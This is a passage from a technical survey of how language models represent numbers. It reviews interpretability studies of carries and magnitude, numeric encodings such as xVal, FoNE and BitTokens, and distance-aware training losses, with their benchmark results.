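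In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) got clearer control over carries in a small model they trained to multiply four-digit numbers. The model got 89% of products right when spaces separated the digits, but 1% without them. The space before each digit of the answer gives the model an extra token at which to prepare that digit, and the carry appears at that token as an angle on a ring.

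They then copied the activations at one of these spaces from a problem with a carry of 5 into a problem with a carry of 10. For one middle column, the digit changed as predicted in up to 84% of cases. For the next column, it did so in only 15%, apparently because the model first computes that carry at a neighbouring space. They paired problems with the same column total, so the activations might hold the finished total instead of the carry.

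General language models have been harder to control. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton could read carries from Olmo-3-7B with probes but could not reliably change them. One method produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases in an early version of the model and 12.5% in the final version. Copying activations directly never worked. The model may spread the carry over many places, or Dalton may have changed the wrong ones.

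A model may also learn to carry without learning place value. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) reports that very small models at first treat the hundreds position as a marker of a carry. This would be enough for adding two-digit numbers, where the hundreds digit can only be 1, but it fails for longer numbers.

### Which models and numbers the evidence covers

The studies consistently find that activations contain information about a number's individual digits and its rough size. Their findings differ more on which of these a model uses, perhaps partly because they tested different numbers and tokenisers.

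| Study | Models | Numbers | Tokens per number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levy and Geva | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 1 to 2,000 | One or two in Llama, one per digit in Mistral |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | One |
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Up to about 1,000 in Llama | One |
| Cacioli | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B | 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 | One in Llama for nearly all, one per digit in the others |
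| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Sums of three 10-digit numbers | One per digit |

The evidence for the helix and the partial rules comes from models that read each number as a single token. Models with single-digit tokens need an extra step to assemble the digits, but they show some of the same patterns. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found digits arranged in circles in one such model, Gemma 2 2B, just before it answered three-digit sums.

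Most of these findings concern activations after one or more layers of processing, so they are compatible with Dutulescu and colleagues' point that token embeddings aren't tied to value. In GPT-J, the helix worked much better after the first layer than on the embeddings.

None of these studies examined the activations of the leading commercial models, which are not public. Those models may represent numbers in similar ways, but their better arithmetic could also come from different methods.

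### What this means for recoded data

A model can apply all of these representations to a recoded value, because they depend on the numeral and not on what it measures. Given the codes 486 and 315, it can recover both values and determine that 486 is larger without information about what either stands for. In the first sample of ages from the section on meaningful constants, these codes mean about 36.5 and 18 years. In the second, they mean about 42.9 and 17.3. The model represents the two numerals' values the same way in both cases, so any difference in how it interprets the codes has to come from the rest of the prompt.

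A compressed number line could also distort the codes. The gaps between codes 100 and 200 and between 800 and 900 both represent 0.83 standard deviations in the original data, but on a logarithmic line the first gap is almost six times as large. A model that relied on rough size would therefore distinguish low values more easily than high ones, even though the zero of the code scale has no meaning. The distortion would be milder for most values, which get codes closer to 500.

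None of these studies tested this prediction. It could apply to MachineLearningLM, because its base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, is one of the three in which Cacioli found logarithmic spacing. But training on millions of tables may have changed how the model represents these integers, and the model can still compare them digit by digit. One could check this by reversing the codes, so that 100 becomes 899, and seeing whether the model's errors move from the high values to the low ones.

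## Encodings and training losses built to carry magnitude

The models in the previous section had to learn a number's value from its tokens. Some researchers have tried to encode the value directly in the vector that represents the number. Others keep the ordinary tokens and change the training loss, the score that training reduces, so that it is higher for a prediction far from the correct number than for a close one.

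### Nine requirements for a single-token encoding

A single-token number encoding represents any number as one token and uses a formula to compute the token's vector from the number's value. Kreitner and colleagues set out nine requirements for such an encoding and used them to judge two existing methods, xVal and FoNE, and their own, BitTokens. The table shows how they judged each method.

| Requirement | Meaning | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
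| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Token efficiency | Every number takes one token | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Uniqueness | Each value has exactly one code, which leads back to that value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Structure | The codes reflect order and distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Scale | The codes cover the sizes and precision needed | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Normalisation | The codes survive the rescaling inside a model | Only from about -5 to 5 | Yes | Yes |
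| 6. Numerical stability | The codes stay accurate in low-precision computation | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Continuity | A small change in value changes the code only slightly | Yes | Yes | Not strictly |
| 8. Robustness | The value can be recovered from a noisy code | Not discussed | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Arithmetic | A network can learn to calculate with the codes | No | No | Yes |

BitTokens predictably does best on the list of nine requirements, which its own designers wrote. The list is still useful because most of the failures in it predict a particular kind of error. But none of the requirements concerns how someone wrote a number or what a model has learned about it from text.

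### xVal: one vector, multiplied by the value

*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) is the simplest of the three methods. It learns a single vector for all numbers and multiplies it by each number's value, so the vector for 6 points in the same direction as the vector for 3 and is twice as long.

The model has two outputs. One predicts the next token as usual. If that token is the number token, the second output supplies the value as a single decimal. Training penalises the squared difference between this decimal and the correct value.

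Language models repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard length, which removes differences in length. Some information about the value survives because the model first adds a vector for the token's position. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and are at right angles before the number's vector is multiplied by its value, x. After rescaling, the number's part of the combined vector has size x/√(1 + x²). This is 0.707 for 1 and 0.832 for 1.5, but 0.988 for 6.5 and 0.990 for 7. Values beyond about 5 become almost indistinguishable, so the data must first be rescaled to fit between -5 and 5.

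Golkar and colleagues also tried using several number vectors, one for each order of magnitude. They multiplied each vector by tanh(x × 10ⁱ), where x is the number being encoded and i differs for each vector. Because tanh levels off at 1, 6.5 and 7 both give values above 0.9999 when i = 0, but when i = -1 they give 0.572 and 0.604, which are easy to tell apart. However, adding vectors tended to make predictions worse for values outside the training data.

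Basic xVal did best on those unseen values. Golkar and colleagues trained small models from scratch on weather records and simulated planetary orbits, and compared xVal with four ways of writing numbers as tokens. In the training simulations, the time step was always 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. When the true step lay between these, models using three of the four token encodings gave only answers that had appeared in training, while the xVal model's answers varied smoothly.

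In the weather test, xVal trained in 9 hours and made slightly smaller errors than the best token encoding, which took 19 hours. xVal did badly at inferring a planet's mass, which the data left very uncertain. Golkar and colleagues suspect that a single decimal output is poorly suited to such cases. xVal outputs only one number, whereas a model that predicts tokens can assign probability to several answers.

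### FoNE: a circle for each power of ten

FoNE, which Zhou, Fu and colleagues presented in 2026, encodes a number x using circles much like those that some language models learn by themselves. For each power of ten T, it stores the coordinates cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T). These are four of the circles for 6.5.

| Positions repeat every | Angle of 6.5 | Cosine | Sine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 23.4° | 0.918 | 0.397 |
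| 10 | 234° | -0.588 | -0.809 |
| 1 | 180° | -1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |

To recover a digit, the decoder compares the point on one circle with the positions of the digits 0 to 9, which are 36 degrees apart. On the circle that repeats every 1, an angle of 180 degrees means that the tenths digit is 5. The next circle is less clear because its angle, 234 degrees, is halfway between 6 (at 216) and 7 (at 252). The extra 18 degrees come from the 0.5, and subtracting them leaves 216, the position of 6.

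In FoNE, every point is at distance 1 from the centre of its circle, so rescaling doesn't erase the value as it does in xVal. FoNE encodes a number's size but not its sign, and Kreitner and colleagues put a separate minus token in front of negative numbers.

### Why circles suit addition better than multiplication

A network can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, with no carries between circles. Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication has no such shortcut.

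1. **One circle is not enough.** On the circle that repeats every 10, 6 and 16 have the same position. But 6 × 0.5 is 3 and 16 × 0.5 is 8, which have different positions. A network that reads only this circle can't find the right position for both products. The same problem arises with any set of circles too small to distinguish all the numbers, because some multiplier will always separate two numbers that look alike.
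2. **Each circle mixes several digits.** The 234 degrees for 6.5 combine the 6 and the 5. Long multiplication needs the digits separately, because it multiplies them in pairs.
3. **The network has to undo the mixing.** It must separate the digits, multiply and add them, carry, and turn the result back into angles. Multiplying the angles first and separating the digits later is no easier, and it amplifies rounding errors.

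Kreitner and colleagues also tried encoding the logarithm of each number. Adding logarithms multiplies the original numbers, so multiplication becomes easy, but addition becomes hard. They tried and failed to build a model that could switch between the two encodings.

The proof rules out a shortcut, but a large enough network might still learn the long method of separating the digits, multiplying and carrying. Models with ordinary digit tokens have to multiply and carry too.

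### BitTokens: the computer's own format

BitTokens uses the standard 64-bit format in which computers store decimals. This format represents a number as a sign, a power of two and a fraction. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², and its reciprocal, about 0.1538, is about 1.2308 × 2⁻³.

| Part | 6.5 | 1/6.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign, 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Power of two plus 1,023, 11 bits | 10000000001 | 01111111100 |
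| Fraction after the leading 1, 52 bits | 101, then 49 zeros | 001110110001… |

The encoder turns each 0 into -1, keeps each 1, and adds the resulting 128 values to a learned vector for the number token. The reciprocal is there to help with division, since dividing by 6.5 is the same as multiplying by 1/6.5. To write a number, the model estimates the probability that each bit is 1, and the decoder rounds these probabilities to 0 or 1.

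Here are the codes for 6.5 in all three methods.

| Method | Code for 6.5 | How the value is recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xVal | 6.5 times one learned vector, after rescaling the data to fit the range | A separate output gives one decimal |
| FoNE | Angles of 23.4°, 234°, 180° and so on | The decoder finds the digit for each circle |
| BitTokens | 64 bits for 6.5 and 64 for 1/6.5 | The decoder rounds each bit to 0 or 1 |

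The bits keep the parts of multiplication separate, though they don't make it trivial. The network can add the exponents and multiply the fractions, and the product of two single bits is 1 only if both are 1.

A drawback of BitTokens is that its training loss scores each bit separately and gives all bits equal weight. In a four-bit example from Kreitner and colleagues, the correct answer is 7, or 0111. A guess of 8 (1000) gets all four bits wrong, while a guess of 3 (0011) gets one wrong. The loss therefore penalises 8 more than 3, although 8 is closer to 7.

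The same thing happens in the full format. If we leave out the reciprocals, 8 differs from 7 in four bits, while 3 differs from 7 in two. Because neighbouring numbers can have quite different codes, BitTokens doesn't strictly meet the continuity requirement, and its "yes" for structure is debatable. Kreitner and colleagues report that their models learned to handle these jumps.

### The comparison on small models

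Kreitner and colleagues tested the encodings in small models trained from scratch on several tasks at once. They used the same set-up to compare single-digit and three-digit tokens. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly correct.

| Task | Single-digit tokens | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest or smallest in a list | 99.1 | 0.1 | 85.9 | 99.9 |
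| Sorting | 95.5 | 0.0 | 57.4 | 99.8 |
| Addition and subtraction | 96.2 | 0.2 | 76.7 | 97.7 |
| Multiplication | 78.4 | 3.0 | 16.4 | 97.8 |
| Division | 51.4 | 1.3 | 13.6 | 98.2 |

BitTokens was also much shorter. A multiplication problem and its answer took an average of 7.9 tokens, compared with 49.7 for single digits.

The test was very difficult for xVal because the numbers ranged in magnitude from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and Kreitner and colleagues had to compress them logarithmically into the range from -5 to 5. The model then couldn't copy a number from a list exactly, which explains its score of zero on sorting.

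FoNE did badly at multiplication and division, as expected from the proof. But it also fell well behind single digits at addition, which its circles should make easy. A small model won't necessarily learn a simple method just because its encoding permits one. The result contrasts with earlier work by FoNE's designers, cited in *Convergent Evolution*, which showed that building in such circles improves arithmetic learning.

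Ordinary tokens were more accurate than BitTokens and FoNE at calculating averages. For this task, Kreitner and colleagues trained a separate model for each encoding and measured roughly what share of 15 significant digits it got right before its first error. Single-digit tokens scored 0.965 and three-digit tokens 0.976, while BitTokens scored 0.534 and FoNE 0.444.

Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the number of times the network runs. To average five numbers, a model has to add them and then divide. With digit tokens, it can compute the result over several runs, but with a single-token encoding, it has to do so in one. Single-digit tokens also did slightly better on powers and standard deviations, though no encoding did well on those.

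The success of BitTokens depended heavily on the order of training. In the main test, all the models practised easy problems before hard ones. Without this ordering, BitTokens' score for multiplication, on the same scale as for averages, fell from 0.991 to 0.385. The score for single-digit tokens fell less, from 0.893 to 0.484, and they outperformed BitTokens at multiplication, addition and division. Ordinary training text isn't sorted by arithmetic difficulty, so a large model trained on it might not benefit as much from BitTokens.

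In another control, Kreitner and colleagues changed BitTokens from base 2 to base 10, and its multiplication score fell to 0.526. If that version still kept the digits separate, mixing digits can't be the only reason FoNE failed, and base 10 must itself be harder for these models.

### Adding the value to ordinary tokens

We can also give a model a number's value along with its digits. Dutulescu and colleagues put an extra token in front of each number, so that 14 becomes a value token followed by `1` and `4`. A small network computes the value token's vector from the number's digits, sign, length and number of decimal places.

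This is harder when the model writes a number, because the value token comes before the digits. The model therefore has to predict the vector first, and training pushes its prediction towards the vector for the correct value. Each training example needs two runs of the model, which doubles the compute needed for training.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's design from scratch on nearly 22 million problems with numbers of up to seven digits. They compared their method to ordinary digit tokens and to NumeroLogic, in which the model writes a number's digit count before the number itself. The table gives percentages of exactly correct answers.

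| Task | Digits only | NumeroLogic | Value token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | 68.7 | 63.3 | 72.4 |
| Addition | 66.0 | 53.3 | 68.2 |
| Multiplication | 24.5 | 54.5 | 36.7 |
| Division, with the answer as a fraction | 46.4 | 31.2 | 64.6 |
| Remainders | 7.6 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

The overall gain of 3.7 points is modest and comes largely from division and multiplication. NumeroLogic did much better at multiplication, so knowing an answer's length in advance can help more than an estimate of its value. The models' vocabulary had no ordinary words, so the test doesn't show how the method affects a model's handling of language.

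FoNE's circles can also be used alongside ordinary tokens. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes an encoder that combines such circles with the logarithm of a number's size and a code for its sign. One design replaces the number's tokens with this encoding, and a second adds the encoding to them.

*A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (Chetverina, 2026) proposes writing place value into the tokens. The number 1234567 becomes `1m` `234k` `567`, with m for millions and k for thousands. After the decimal point, groups of three digits get the suffixes p, pp and so on, with zeros added to complete the last group. The numbers 9.11 and 9.9 become `9` `.` `110p` and `9` `.` `900p`, so a model could compare 110 with 900 instead of 11 with 9.

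The scheme could use up to 10,000 new combined tokens, or 10 separate suffix tokens, which would make the text longer. It addresses a gap, since ordinary number tokens don't record place value. But Chetverina leaves all experiments to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the scheme helps.

### Why the standard loss ignores distance

Language models normally learn with a loss called cross-entropy. For each token, the loss is -ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

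Suppose the correct digit is 5. Models A and B both give 5 a probability of 60%, but A puts the other 40% on 6 and B puts it on 9. Both have a cross-entropy of -ln 0.6, or about 0.51, although 9 is four times as far from 5 as 6 is.

### The number token loss

Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, add a second term to cross-entropy whenever the correct token is a number. They tested two main versions. If pᵥ is the probability of a number token with value v, and y is the correct value, the two terms are:

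- **Squared error**: (y - Σ pᵥv)², which compares the correct value with the model's average prediction.
- **Wasserstein distance**: Σ pᵥ|y - v|, which weights each wrong value's distance by its probability.

| Correct digit 5 | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Wasserstein distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A: 60% on 5, 40% on 6 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Model B: 60% on 5, 40% on 9 | 0.51 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
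| Model C: 50% on 1, 50% on 9 | Infinite | 0 | 4 |

Model C shows a flaw in the squared error. Its average prediction is exactly 5, so this term is zero even though the model gives 5 no probability. Adding cross-entropy penalizes such cases, but the Wasserstein version avoids the problem by itself, and Zausinger and colleagues recommend that version. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues independently developed the squared-error version in *Better autoregressive regression with LLMs via regression-aware fine-tuning* (2025).

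Zausinger and colleagues multiply the extra loss term by 0.3 by default. With this weight, the Wasserstein version gives a total loss of 0.63 for model A and 0.99 for model B. The extra term adds about 1% to the computation needed for the loss, and it didn't affect answer quality in a reading test with few numbers.

The number token loss works best with single-digit tokens, where the furthest wrong digit is at most nine times as far away as the nearest. In vocabularies with longer number tokens, one token with a very large value can dominate the loss. On a task of rating how funny jokes are, the number token loss reduced the typical error from 2.01 to 1.97 with the model's original tokeniser. With single-digit tokens, the error fell from 2.02 to 1.81, about the same as for a model with a dedicated numeric output.

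Even when each digit is its own token, the loss scores each digit separately, so it penalizes an error of one in the hundreds place the same as an error of one in the units place. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) tries to overcome such limits by using reinforcement learning to train models that write numeric predictions as tokens.

### DIST2Loss

*Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIST2Loss, which changes the training target. Standard cross-entropy compares the model's probabilities with a target of 100% for the correct token. DIST2Loss adds a comparison with a softer target that also gives some probability to tokens with nearby values. This target gives a token with value v a probability proportional to exp(-(v - y)²/τ), where y is the correct value and τ controls how far the probability spreads.

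If the correct digit is 5 and τ is 1, the softer target gives 56% to 5, about 21% each to 4 and 6, 1% each to 3 and 7, and almost nothing to digits further away. Chung and colleagues give the comparison with this target a weight of 0.1 and cross-entropy a weight of 1. The total loss is then lowest when the model gives 96% to 5 and about 2% each to 4 and 6.

Here are some results for both losses, as percentages of correct answers or successful attempts.

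| Task | Model | Extra loss | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics questions like those in training | T5-Base | Number token loss | 64 | 75 |
| Harder mathematics questions | T5-Base | Number token loss | 36.7 | 43.2 |
| School-level word problems | T5-3B | Number token loss | 13.5 | 17.7 |
| Robot tasks, 1,000 training examples | LLaVA-1.5 | DIST2Loss | 46.2 | 51.5 |
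| Robot tasks, 100,000 training examples | LLaVA-1.5 | DIST2Loss | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| Judging answers from other models | Llama 3.1 8B | DIST2Loss | 75.3 | 85.3 |

The robot results suggest that distance matters most when data are scarce. With enough examples, a model can learn from the data alone which positions are close together. Chung and colleagues also tried giving the number tokens extra weight without using their distances. With 1,000 examples, this lowered the robot's success rate to 44.6%, so the gain there must have come from the distances.

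The distances mattered less in another test by Chung and colleagues, in which a Llama model had to continue a straight line from a few points. DIST2Loss reduced the model's average error from 0.113 to 0.092. A target that treats all wrong digits alike reduced it to 0.099, which is about two thirds of that gain. Many of the paper's results are based on a single run, so small differences could be due to chance.

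The effect of the number token loss varies similarly between models. On multiplication, it almost halved the average relative error of one of IBM's Granite models but reduced that of the largest GPT-2 by only 7%. In the more recent *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict households' economic behaviour, fine-tuning with the number token loss gave better numeric and probability predictions than ordinary fine-tuning.

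### Keeping constants recognisable

An encoding can represent magnitude well and still lose the exact value of a meaningful constant. Golkar and colleagues tested this by having models look up a number in a short list and repeat it. xVal had the smallest average error of the three encodings they compared, but it got only 6% of the numbers right to three significant figures. An encoding with one ordinary token for each number got 99.9% right, and digit tokens got 91%.

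A model with xVal may therefore represent an age as about 18 without representing whether it is above or below 18. Zero is an exception because multiplying the vector by zero removes it completely. This makes zero easy to recognise, as long as any earlier rescaling leaves zero unchanged.

FoNE and BitTokens assign distinct codes to 17, 18 and 19, and a decoder can recover each number exactly. But they lack a separate embedding for each familiar number. In an ordinary model, the embedding of the token `18` can come to encode facts about adulthood during training. In these two methods, a formula fixes the code for 18, so later layers have to recognise the code and link it to those facts. Kreitner and colleagues leave open how well models with BitTokens can memorise numerical facts.

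Single-token encodings also discard how a number was written, so software versions such as 9.1 and 9.10 get the same encoding. Chetverina's suffixes have the same problem, and she suggests an optional token that records the number of decimal places. The suffixes leave whole numbers below 1,000 unchanged, so 18 stays `18`.

The value token of Dutulescu and colleagues is safer for constants because the original digits follow it. The distance-aware losses don't change the input, so a model can recognise an 18 in its prompt as well as before. But they treat 17 as a good guess for 18, which is wrong when the number determines whether someone may vote. The distance between digits also means nothing in postcodes and telephone numbers.

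If a program has already recoded 18 as 315, all of these methods will carry the magnitude of 315.

### Adding them to an existing model

The methods differ greatly in how much of a model they change.

| Method | What has to change | Models in the tests above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xVal, FoNE, BitTokens | How the model reads and writes numbers | Trained from scratch |
| Value token | One extra token per number and the network that computes it | Trained from scratch |
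| Suffixes | The tokeniser and the embeddings of new tokens | None |
| Number token loss | The training loss, preferably with single-digit tokens | Already trained: T5, GPT-2, Granite |
| DIST2Loss | The training loss | Already trained: Llama, LLaVA |

The losses are the easiest to adopt, because a developer can fine-tune an existing model with one of them and then use the model exactly as before. Changing the encoding is riskier, because a trained model has learned to work with its old number tokens. Ni concludes from several studies that design changes which help models trained from scratch often can't be applied to models already trained.

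It may be possible to add a new number token to a trained model and fine-tune it, but the experiments described here didn't test this. Kreitner and colleagues also list practical problems that a large model would have to solve, such as finding numbers in differently formatted text and choosing how many decimal places to write.

No public evidence shows that any leading general model uses one of these methods. All eight leading models that Kreitner and colleagues examined split numbers into ordinary tokens. Claude's token counts rise with the length of a number, so it does not use one token per number. *DEL* (2026) lists GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral among the models trained with the standard loss. Companies rarely publish every detail of their training, so a distance-aware loss would be easier to miss than a new tokeniser.

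Specialised systems have more reason to use these encodings than general models do. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026), for example, uses sines and cosines to feed prices into a product recommendation model. Such a system has to read prices but doesn't have to write them back out. A general model can run code for exact arithmetic, so its developer has little reason to change how it represents every number.
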